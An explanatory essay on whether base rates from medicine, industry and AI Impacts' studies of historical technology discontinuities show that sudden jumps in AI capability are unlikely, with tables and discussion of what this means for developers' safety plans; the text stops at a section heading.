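# Base rates from other sciences as evidence about sudden jumps in AI capability

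## What does it mean to forecast AI jumps from other sciences?

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve steadily, while others think it could go from modest abilities to world-changing ones in a single leap. To judge how likely such a leap is, some forecasters look at the history of other fields. They ask how often a discovery in medicine or physics changed anything outside the laboratory within a few years, or how often the speed of ships or the power of explosives suddenly rose far above its earlier trend. They find that both are uncommon and conclude that a sudden leap in AI is unlikely too. Critics reply that AI is unlike those fields.

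### Forecasting from past cases

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. Forecasters can use it as a starting estimate for a new case before they know the details. For example, an insurer who knows only that a driver is 19 years old starts from the accident rate of 19-year-old drivers, then adjusts the estimate after learning more.

*Beware the 'inside view'* describes a forecast made by a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led in the 1970s. The team was writing a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, Kahneman asked the members to write down privately how long they would need to finish a draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled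 that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier Fox had estimated about two years, like everyone else, because he had not connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own. The team finished the book eight years later.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's original method the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the plan and the causes in the case at hand. The *outside view* means forecasting from the record of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect statistics from past cases, and that forecasts from the inside view are too optimistic.

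The textbook story is weaker evidence for the outside view than it looks, as Kahneman admits. The base rate came from one man's memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast a fluke. His general case for the method depends on the forecaster choosing the reference class properly. That choice is fairly easy for a textbook but harder for an advance in AI, where the candidates include all scientific discoveries, all technologies with a measurable performance, and all computer software. These classes may have different base rates.

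### The argument in premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning from other sciences runs as follows:

1. Most scientific discoveries have no quick practical effect.
2. Advances in AI are discoveries of the same kind.
3. Therefore, a given advance in AI will probably not cause a sudden leap.

Premise 1 is a claim about frequency, so researchers can check it by counting. *Practical impact* here means use of a discovery outside research, at a scale that changes what people or organisations do. The *translation lag* is the time between the discovery and that use. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, published an essay on major inventions that comes close to the premise. Its author observed that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing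 ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not yield enough to save the first patient. The observation is an impression from a sample of famous inventions. The author had not tested it statistically, and gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong.

Premise 2 is needed to apply the old cases to AI. AI can differ from penicillin or steamships, as long as the differences give no reason to expect a different outcome. The same essay calls AI unlikely to fit the usual pattern fully, but still argues that the pattern should inform forecasters' starting estimates.

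The conclusion is about any given advance, so a leap could still be likely across many advances. If each advance independently had a one percent chance of causing a leap, the chance of at least one leap in a hundred advances would be about 63 percent.

Forecasters who reason in this general way often start from something other than how many discoveries soon found a practical use. AI Impacts and the economist Robin Hanson, for example, start from how smoothly progress accumulates. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. It first considers how likely a large jump would be if we knew only that AGI is a technology, and concludes that the probability is "quite low". It then examines arguments that AGI is special, and finds them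 uncompelling "but not decisively so". Hanson reasons from a field's *lumpiness*, the degree to which its progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, reports that he believes most academic progress is not lumpy and AI is no exception, in which case people should get plenty of warning before anything dramatic happens.

### Two rates in one argument

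The word "leap" in the conclusion could mean either that an advance quickly changes life outside the laboratory or that a measured ability suddenly rises far above its earlier trend. These meanings call for different base rates. For the first, the relevant rate is the *rate of quick use*, the share of discoveries that are soon put to practical use. For the second, the relevant rate is the *rate of jumps*, which is how often a technology's performance departs abruptly from its trend.

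To measure the rate of jumps, researchers need a unit of size. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) supplies one. A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once. For a trend that rises by a fixed amount each year, the calculation is:

size in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ yearly rate − years elapsed

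AI Impacts recorded discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and classed those of a hundred years or more as large. Many past trends are irregular, which makes it hard to judge whether a new point is a discontinuity. The group therefore called a discontinuity *robust* only where, in its judgement, the past trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would reach the new point.

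An invented example shows how the two rates can differ. Suppose physicists are working on materials that turn heat directly into electricity. The record efficiency is 10 percent and has been rising by half a percentage point a year. Two years later, a group announces a material that reaches 21 percent. The gain of 11 points would have taken 22 years at the old rate but took two, so the discontinuity is 20 years. However, the material works only in a vacuum, crumbles after an hour and contains an element that costs more than gold, so no power station or car maker ever uses it. The discovery would count as a jump but not as a quick use.

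A large jump on one measure may not bring an equally large gain in usefulness. In a 2020 update for AI Impacts, Katja Grace described the Paris Gun, a German cannon from the First World War that fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record the group knew of was around one mile. The shells carried little explosive, and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

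An invention can be adopted widely or quickly without causing a sudden jump in a related metric. Surgeons successfully used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the laser's invention in 1960, according to AI Impacts' essay on inventions, but the only discontinuity the group found in the maximum brightness of artificial light came from explosive argon flashes in the 1940s. Penicillin became a standard treatment for syphilis without causing a discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from the disease. Nuclear weapons are rare in combining a huge jump in energy per unit of weight with military use in the same year as the first test.

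The two rates also have different denominators. The rate of quick use is per discovery, including the many discoveries that no engineer ever tried to apply. Grace guessed, after glancing at a list of about 70 notable advances in twentieth-century basic science, that far fewer had immediately brought a new capability and that most were more like a better understanding of pulsars. The rate of jumps is per trend, per year of a trend, or per new data point. Trends exist only for quantities that someone cared enough about to keep measuring, which excludes most of science. So when AI Impacts reports ten events that clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of schedule, we can't convert that figure into a share of discoveries.

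Removing the ambiguity leaves two arguments. The first is that most discoveries do not become useful soon, so a given AI advance will probably not soon change what people and organisations do. The second is that performance trends seldom jump, so the trend in AI performance probably will not jump either. A forecaster can consistently accept one and reject the other.

### Three things that might jump

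A forecaster who has settled on the rate of jumps must still say which quantity they expect to jump. People arguing about sudden progress in AI mix up at least three.

The most familiar kind of jump is in capability over calendar time. A *capability jump* in this sense is a rise in what AI systems can do that is far larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. This differs from faster growth, which can produce large gains over a few years without any single result being far above the one before it. For example, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on the group's index of capabilities began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024.

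Capability can also jump relative to *inputs*, meaning that developers suddenly get more capability from the computing power, data and research effort they put in. Suppose that an index of capability gains ten points with every tenfold increase in computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the index would gain about six points a year. If one company increased its computing power a hundredfold within a year, the index would gain 20 points, more than three years' worth of normal progress. This would be a jump on a chart of the index against time, but the new point would lie exactly on the trend line if the index were plotted against computing power. A new training method that delivered the same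 20 points with no additional computing power, data or staff would be a jump on both charts.

The difference between a jump over calendar time and a jump relative to inputs matters most if AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, because research effort could then multiply in a short time. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind see a significant chance that this would produce a large jump over calendar time, but they expect capability to stay roughly in line with inputs, since the amount of research would also have risen sharply. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise combines two claims in *An Alien Mind*. He expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years if development continues on its path, and he also holds that, over several years, AI becomes more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers. Both can be true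 if the computers grow fast enough.

AI's effects on society are a separate question from its capability. *AI as Normal Technology*, as summarised in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, predicts that AI will transform the world as electricity and the internet did, but gradually, over decades. This prediction is about how fast people and institutions put AI to use, so it could still hold if test scores rose suddenly. Society could also change suddenly while capability improves steadily, through a *threshold effect*, in which steady progress on one quantity produces a sudden change in another once the first passes a critical value. Aircraft improved year by year after 1903, but they affected the record for crossing the Atlantic only when they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they reached that range in 1919, a single flight raised the record speed about fourfold.

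These distinctions are easy to lose when "continuous" is used loosely. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts a "discontinuous" world with a "continuous" one and treats the latter as more manageable. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that forecasters use "continuous" to mean "on trend", which is compatible with very fast change. This single-author reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that opposes the race to build superintelligence. It goes too far in reading OpenAI as predicting centuries of change within a few years, since OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would *start* within a few years. But its objection to the word still holds, because change can follow a smooth trend and still happen faster than people can respond.

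### Why the answer matters for safety

Developers choose their safety methods partly based on the kind of progress they expect. OpenAI once pictured AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. Under that view, it could only practice for the moment, and it treated weak systems with disproportionate caution, as when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and tries to learn from each how to make the next one safe.

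Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on what Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. They make no such assumption about calendar time. If the assumption holds, developers can test their safeguards on today's systems, find the flaws that appear as capabilities grow, and prepare for the next few increases in scale without defending against an arbitrarily powerful system. If progress becomes very fast in calendar time, they would use AI systems to help the safety work keep up. Their evidence for the assumption includes the low base rates of jumps in other technologies.

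They think surprises in AI progress are tolerable as long as no model goes from complete inability to reliable success at a task in one step, surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and any sudden gain stays within a narrow skill. A model that suddenly became excellent at one part of a complex attack would probably still fail at the other parts, but a jump across all skills at once would remove that protection.

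Proposals for regulating the pace of AI also assume that capability will not jump suddenly. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require laboratories to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A laboratory can stop at such a limit only if its systems don't jump past it. If one training run carried a system past several limits at once, the laboratory would be checking its safeguards after the system already had the new capabilities.

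## How often does a scientific discovery find a practical use soon?

The evidence that most scientific discoveries have no quick practical effect comes mainly from medicine, which has better records than most fields of what happens to an idea after publication. Researchers publish their trials, and regulators license drugs on known dates. Some researchers take a batch of discoveries and follow each one forward, while others start with successful treatments and work back to the original discovery. Working backward shows how long the successes took, but it can't show how many discoveries fail, as following them forward can, because the sample includes only successes.

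### Following promising papers forward

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) is the best-known count that follows discoveries forward in time. It tracked 101 articles, published in six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, which clearly stated that their technology promised a new therapy or a new way to prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of them had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Regulators had licensed five of the technologies for clinical use, and doctors used only one of the five extensively.

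About 5 percent of the promising findings therefore became licensed treatments within roughly 20 years, and 1 percent became common ones. With so few cases, sampling error alone would allow a true licensing rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. A longer wait would probably raise these rates only a little, since findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, by Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends animal experiments, points out that eflornithine, which came out of one of the 101 papers, is now an important licensed treatment for sleeping sickness. The group counts eflornithine and one other therapy as extensive successes, which would raise the total from one to three in 101.

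Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of progress. When the original paper had at least one industry author, clinical testing came about eight times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 19). *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) later put the effect at tenfold for industry authors and threefold for industry support. Neither figure shows whether companies sped up the work or joined the projects that were already closest to a product.

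Cancer research appears to do better. For *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, Waters and Prasad (2021) searched for articles from 1999 to 2009 that mentioned cancer along with "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough". They kept 88 articles on treatments or prevention still at an experimental stage. By June 2020, doctors had adopted the therapies in 17 of the articles, or 19 percent. Nine came into use within five years of the article and 14 within ten.

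Much of that speed arises because Waters and Prasad measured from articles that appeared well after the discoveries behind the drugs. They included reviews and commentaries, some of which were published when a drug was nearly ready. One article on the drug imatinib came out in the year that regulators approved it for the tumour in question, and one on a vaccine against cervical cancer appeared about four months before approval. They also matched articles to drugs generously. A 2003 article on therapies that block the growth of a tumour's blood vessels counts as a success because regulators approved one such drug, bevacizumab, five months later. Adoption was also a fairly low standard of success. Only eight of the 88 articles concerned a therapy that lengthened patients' lives, and the median gain was 2.8 months.

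*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) tracked therapies from their first published animal test. It drew on 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40 percent had reached a randomised trial, and 5 percent had gained approval.

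This matches the 5 percent from 2003, but the agreement is partly luck. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke, and only 1 percent of those won approval. That leaves a rate of roughly 10 percent for the rest. The rate for cancer was 20 percent, but there were only 15 cancer therapies.

For the therapies that won approval, the median time from first animal test to approval was ten years. Since only 5 percent of the therapies won approval, about 2 or 3 percent did so within a decade. This estimate rests on about 14 approvals, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. Ten years is also not the typical wait for a therapy entering animal testing, because such a therapy would most likely never win approval.

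A low approval rate need not mean that the science was wrong. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 review that argues for alternatives to animal testing, cautions that a therapy can miss approval because of poor commercial prospects, lack of funds, manufacturing difficulties or a badly designed trial. The reason a therapy fails matters a great deal when judging whether animal tests mislead, but less when estimating the rate of quick use, because patients go without the treatment either way.

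The definition of success can change the rate more than the choice of disease. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) collected 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in small animals. They found evidence of progress to human trials for 251 of them (20 percent), and from these identified 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify. Only three (3.6 percent) were the first of their kind and won approval for the injury that the researchers had treated in animals. Counting later drugs of the same type and other qualified successes raises the share to 8 percent. Adding drugs approved only in certain countries raises it to 14 percent, and adding drugs approved for some other condition raises it to 49 percent.

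Entwistle and colleagues prefer the 3.6 percent figure because they want to know how well animal tests predict human results. For practical use, a drug that treats a different disease still counts. But several of the drugs in that group, including statins and the antibiotic minocycline, were already on sale when the animal studies took place, so those studies didn't bring them into use. All of these percentages also leave out drugs that never reached a human trial, so the success rate among all drugs tested in animals must be lower than 3.6 percent by the strict definition.

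Evidence from medicine suggests that a forecaster would struggle to improve on the base rate by picking out the discoveries with the best early results. Ioannidis describes a study of 1,026 agents that researchers had tested in animals as treatments for acute stroke. The agents that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. Among the injury treatments that Entwistle and colleagues examined, the four with the highest rates of progress from animal studies to human trials all failed or gave inconclusive results in the definitive trials.

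### Working back from successful treatments

In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues worked backwards from treatments to their discovery. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on the study, they looked for treatments claimed to be effective in at least one study that was published from 1990 to 2004 and had at least 1,000 citations, and found 32. For each, they counted the years from the earliest journal article on preparing, isolating or synthesising the substance, or the earliest patent, to the first highly cited article.

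The median translation lag for the treatments studied was 24 years, and the middle half took between 14 and 44 years, according to the extracts in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. When the researchers dated each discovery from the first drug of the same general type, the median rose to 27 years. Hopkin's *Drugs Move Slowly through Development Pipeline* mentions a fast case, an HIV drug that went from patent through clinical trials in four years.

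The 24-year figure that people usually quote from this study includes some treatments for which later studies contradicted the highly cited claims or found smaller benefits. The median lag was 17 years for treatments whose claims held up and 44 years for those whose claims did not. Vitamin E, an example of the second group, had been available for decades before non-randomised studies in the 1990s suggested implausibly large survival benefits. The 17-year figure is therefore a better guide to how long a sound discovery takes to find a practical use.

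The choice of sample could also have affected the lag. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* objects that a threshold of 1,000 citations favours treatments for common or high-profile diseases. The sample omitted bone marrow transplants, the important antibody drugs for cancer, all proteins made by genetic engineering and all genetic tests. If some of these reached patients quickly, the median for all successful medical advances could be well below 24 years.

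Researchers must decide when a discovery happened, however they choose their sample. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, reconstructed the histories of seven treatments and health policies. They measured the time from when someone first defined a specific intervention and selected it for testing to when Britain began to introduce it widely. The antipsychotic drug olanzapine took 20 years, the blood-pressure drug amlodipine 23, and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression 49. For smoking, they measured from the first evidence of a link with ill health to restrictions on tobacco advertising. The lag was 26 years to the ban on television advertising and 54 years to the wider ban.

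The start point matters just as much for drugs. In a companion *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector* (2015), Hanney and colleagues compared estimates from other researchers, mostly for drugs on the American market:

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial | Regulator's decision | 8.1 |
| Filing of the patent | First launch | 9.5 |
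| Start of laboratory and animal testing | Marketing approval | 12.5 |
| Key enabling discovery | Market introduction | 24.4 |

The estimates come from different sets of drugs, so the gaps between the rows are only approximate. Even so, a forecaster could cite a careful study of drug development for a lag of either eight years or 24 years.

This problem also affects the best-known number in the field, the claim that research takes 17 years on average to reach practice. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* traces its popularity to Morris, Wooding and Grant's 2011 review of 23 papers, "The answer is 17 years, what is the question?" Three of the estimates they reviewed came out at 17 years, but Hanney and colleagues note that these measured different, if overlapping, parts of the process. In one of the three, 17 years was the top of a range from ten to 17 years between a drug's discovery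 and its sale, and the mean was 12. The 2008 study's figure of 17 years for sound treatments is also a coincidence, since it measured the time from the first description of a substance to a famous paper about it. The agreement between these numbers is therefore not evidence that 17 years is a constant of medical research.

Another weakness of backward tracing is that the investigator must decide which earlier work was essential. In the 1970s, Comroe and Dripps traced major advances in heart and lung medicine back to the research behind them and concluded that 40 percent of the essential articles had no clinical aim when written. Grant and colleagues later repeated the study with a revised method and classed between 2 and 21 percent of the research as basic. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a paper critical of animal experiments, quotes the Grant team's verdict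 that the original work was "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Two teams can thus study similar successes and disagree about how much basic science contributed to them.

Tracing backward turns up discoveries that a forward count would miss. In 1971 the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed treating cancer by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels. According to Science-Based Medicine, about thirty years passed before doctors had a drug that worked this way. An investigator who followed Folkman's paper forward for 20 years would have recorded a failure, which is correct for the question of quick use but doesn't show that the idea was useless.

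### Firms, products and patents

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly worked backward from what companies sell. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed research executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries, including chemicals, metals, electrical equipment and information processing. He asked what share of the new products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 had depended on academic research no more than 15 years old. A product or process counted if the firm believed that without the research it would have come at least a year later or not at all. On average, 11 percent of new products and 9 percent of new processes met this test.

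For these innovations, the average time from the academic finding to the first sale was about seven years. The average for medical treatments was much longer, at 24 years, but Mansfield's definitions explain some of the difference. He excluded older research, so no lag in his data could exceed 15 years. He also counted from the last finding a product needed, while the 2008 medical study counted from the earliest description of a substance. The 15-year limit may have mattered less than one would expect, because an earlier study by Gellman, which Mansfield cites, had no such limit and found an average of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973.

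Mansfield (1998) repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. According to AcaWiki's summary, more than 10 percent of new products and processes again depended on recent academic research, and the lag was shorter than before. For drugs and medical products, the lag fell only slightly, from an average of 8.8 years in the first period to 8.5 in the second, according to Hanney and colleagues.

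The 11 percent is the share of products that needed a recent academic discovery, not the share of academic discoveries that lead to a product. If a firm launched 100 products and 11 relied on university research, the survey result would be the same whether universities had produced 20 relevant findings in that period or 20,000. Mansfield's surveys therefore can't show what share of discoveries find a quick use.

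Discoveries that do find a practical use can matter commercially within a few years. Mansfield estimated that products launched between 1982 and 1985 that could not have appeared on time without recent academic research had sales of about $24 billion in 1985. That was 3 percent of the total sales of the major firms in the seven industries. The executives' estimates were rough, and a few firms with very large sales strongly influenced the total.

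Scientific knowledge reaches companies faster than finished products reach customers. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) measured how long scientists take to cite one another's papers, and found that the most common lag between universities and firms was about three years. These citations show when company scientists drew on a result in their own writing, but many of those results may never have contributed to anything the company sold.

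Patents let researchers look for practical uses of almost the whole of science. Inventors must cite earlier work in their patents, including scientific papers, and those papers cite older papers. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) used these citations to build a network of 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles, and looked for a chain from each article to a later patent. Kellogg Insight reports that they found one for 80 percent of the papers that had at least one citation, a higher figure than Jones had expected.

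The 80 percent figure and the 5 percent figure from medicine measure very different things. Ahmadpoor and Jones set no deadline, so a paper counts even if the patent came decades later. The typical chain was two to four citations long, so most of the papers were linked to a patent only through other papers. They also left out papers that nobody ever cited. And the owner of a patent may never make or sell the invention. Their result is good evidence that most cited research has some connection to later invention, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries had a practical impact within a few years.

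*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* applies similar reasoning to medical research by counting the citation steps between a laboratory paper and a study in humans. It treats the time to the first human study as a lower bound on the translation lag, since a human study may not lead to a treatment.

### The choice of starting set

The success rate of discoveries depends heavily on which ones the investigator chooses to follow. The 101 papers in the 2003 study, for example, came from a much larger pool. According to a commentary by Crowley from the same year, quoted by Understanding Animal Research, the search included about 25,000 articles, of which about 500 contained some potential claim to future use in humans. Crowley also wrote that about 100 articles had resulted in a clinical trial, but this appears to be a slip, because 101 was the number of promising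 papers and only 27 of those led to a randomised trial.

The five licensed treatments give a different rate for each starting set:

| Starting set | Number | Share licensed by October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All articles in the search | about 25,000 | at least 0.02% |
| Articles with some claim to use in humans | about 500 | at least 1% |
| Articles that clearly promised a therapy or preventive | 101 | 5% |
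| Findings that reached a published randomised trial | 27 | 19% |
| Findings with a favourable randomised trial | 19 | 26% |

The percentages in the top two rows are minimums because Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues followed only the 101 papers. Some of the other 24,900 may have led to treatments their authors did not foresee, or contributed to treatments other people developed. Critics and defenders of basic research who quote 0.02 percent, or the 0.004 percent from counting only the one widely used treatment, assume that none of those 24,900 papers contributed to a treatment.

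In each successive row of the table, the investigator picked the set with more knowledge of how the work turned out. A forecaster should use the row that matches what they know about the new case. A rate of 26 percent is far too high if they know only that someone has published a paper, and 5 percent is too low if the discovery has already passed a rigorous test in the conditions where people would use it.

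Prize-winning discoveries would make a poor starting set for the same reason. Committees often give prizes years after the work, when they can see what came of it, and may choose a discovery because it proved useful. A high rate of use among the winners would then be weak evidence about the prospects of a newly announced discovery. Lists of scientific milestones have this problem too, although historians often choose milestones for their intellectual importance, which works against the bias. Grace's guess about notable advances in basic science is informative for that reason, but she didn't trace the advances one by one.

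### How far the premise holds in each field

The premise is best supported for new medical treatments. A laboratory finding published with the promise of a therapy has about a one in 20 chance of becoming a licensed treatment within two decades. The chance within one decade is lower, except when the counting starts late, as it did for many of the cancer articles. The forward counts included treatments and preventives but left out diagnostic tests and laboratory instruments, which may take a different amount of time to reach users.

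In manufacturing, the surveys support the weaker claim that new products rarely depend on very recent academic work, and that those that do usually appear several years after it. It is unknown whether most industrially relevant discoveries go unused, because Mansfield and Gellman did not count the ones that did.

For science as a whole, the premise is plausible only if it refers to direct and quick use. The patent network is strong evidence against the claim that most research never contributes to technology. A discovery can also be important to a later invention even if no one can say when its practical use began.

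None of the forward counts starts from discoveries in physics, mathematics or computer science. A forecaster who applies the 5 percent figure to one of those fields is extrapolating from medicine, and there is some reason to expect fields to differ. In Mansfield's first survey, the share of new products that depended on recent academic research ranged from 1 percent in the oil industry to 27 percent in drugs, and was 11 percent in information processing. Much of that variation seems to reflect how heavily firms invested in research. Once Mansfield accounted for this, the differences between industries were not statistically significant.

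## How often does the performance of a technology jump?

Forecasters need long records of measured performance to estimate how often performance jumps. The low base rates that Shah and colleagues cite come partly from historical case studies that AI Impacts began collecting in 2015.

### How AI Impacts measured a jump

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts asked Facebook and Quora users for examples of sudden jumps in technology, offered a bounty on its website, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It collected around ninety suggestions, including inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and trends, such as the height of buildings. The published results cover 21 areas of technology, and around fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

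They then chose what to measure. A better cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries. The researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street after her household found the cheapest shop. They also excluded the first step of any metric that starts at zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production and so, by the group's measure, made infinitely many years of progress.

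The researchers estimated the past rate of progress for each new data point that had at least two earlier ones. They assumed the trend was linear (rising by a fixed amount each year) or exponential (rising by a fixed percentage) unless the data very clearly had another shape. If a trend had been flat until 1967 and steep afterwards, they might use only the rate since 1967. They changed the rate they expected next only after two surprising points in a row.

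The last step was to convert the gain into years. In the group's own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

The calculation subtracts the years that passed, so a technology that does not improve for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once does not count as having jumped.

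The size of the discontinuity depends on whether the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. An increase of two units a year from 600 is annual growth of a third of a percent. If that percentage had stayed constant, the rise from 600 to 800 would have taken about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be 81 years instead of 95. The difference is greater for bigger jumps. If the new development had reached 6,000 units, the linear calculation would give 2,695 years and the exponential one about 690.

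Measuring a jump in years of progress also obscures how much the technology improved. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from five metres to 13. At that rate, 11 extra centimetres is a century of progress. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. A hundred-year jump on that trend would be a sudden fall in price by a factor of nearly 40,000. Century-long jumps are therefore much easier to achieve in slow fields than in fast ones.

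Finally, Grace judged which of the discontinuities were robust, meaning clear breaks from an established trend.

### The results

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress. Fifteen contained a jump of at least a hundred years, and 12 (32 percent) contained one that was both that large and robust. In total there were 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 20 were robust, and 14 were both robust and at least a hundred years in size.

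Those 14 jumps came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The first great Egyptian pyramid, for instance, broke three records for the height of structures. Four of the ten events introduced faster ways to send people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic. If we count areas of technology instead of trends, nine of the 21 areas had a large robust jump, or 43 percent, compared with 32 percent of trends. A single flight in 1919 caused a jump in two of those nine areas, passenger travel and the delivery of military payloads.

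The frequency looks very different depending on the unit:

| Unit | Large robust jumps |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| New data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of a trend's total progress, on average | 14% |

A forecaster should start from a 1.4 percent chance that the next record on a measure will be a jump, and about a 1 percent chance of a jump in the next ten years, since the yearly rate is one in a thousand. Jumps' share of progress is higher, at 14 percent, because each one contributes so much. Among the trends that had a large robust jump, such jumps made up 4.9 percent of new data points and 38 percent of the progress.

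The yearly rate is the least stable of these numbers. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged them. When it pooled the years of all its metrics, it got only about 0.02 percent a year, because a few trends stretch back thousands of years with hardly any data.

Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the group later found many jumps where it had not been looking for them. She expects the data still contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the large or moderate robust events.

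Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

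### Which metrics jump most

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measured. A product feature, such as the size of a ship, is a desirable property of a usable thing but far from a full measure of how well it serves its purpose. A technical feature is a basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light source. A product performance metric, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, comes closer to measuring how well the product serves its purpose.

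| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.3 for product performance, possibly because designers can push a single feature very far by sacrificing the others. Grace suggests that German engineers could have built something like the Paris Gun years earlier, but that nobody wanted a gun with such a long range and so little accuracy or explosive power. Those weaknesses would have lowered the gun's score on a measure of overall military usefulness.

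Another reason, according to Shah and colleagues, is that overall performance usually depends on many partly independent subproblems, so a leap on one of them has a smaller effect on the total. If so, the simplest measures should jump most, but the evidence on that is mixed. Grace points out that the eight trends in basic physical quantities were not especially jumpy, although they should depend on fewer parts than a finished product.

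Comparing 73 jumps with two also overstates the difference between product features and performance metrics. These counts include jumps that were not robust, and many of the jumps come from closely related series. At least 37 of the 73 are in the heights of structures or the sizes of British warships. If we count trends instead, 13 of the 16 for product features had at least one jump, compared with two of the six for performance metrics. Six trends are also too few to show that large jumps in performance are rare. If 39 percent of all such trends contained a hundred-year jump, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that a random sample of six had none.

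Only three of the metrics, including the cost-effectiveness of explosives, were meant to capture a technology's overall value after costs. AI Impacts found no jumps in these, but Grace warns that they were particularly hard to measure, so the group could easily have missed some.

### Why the 32 percent is probably too high

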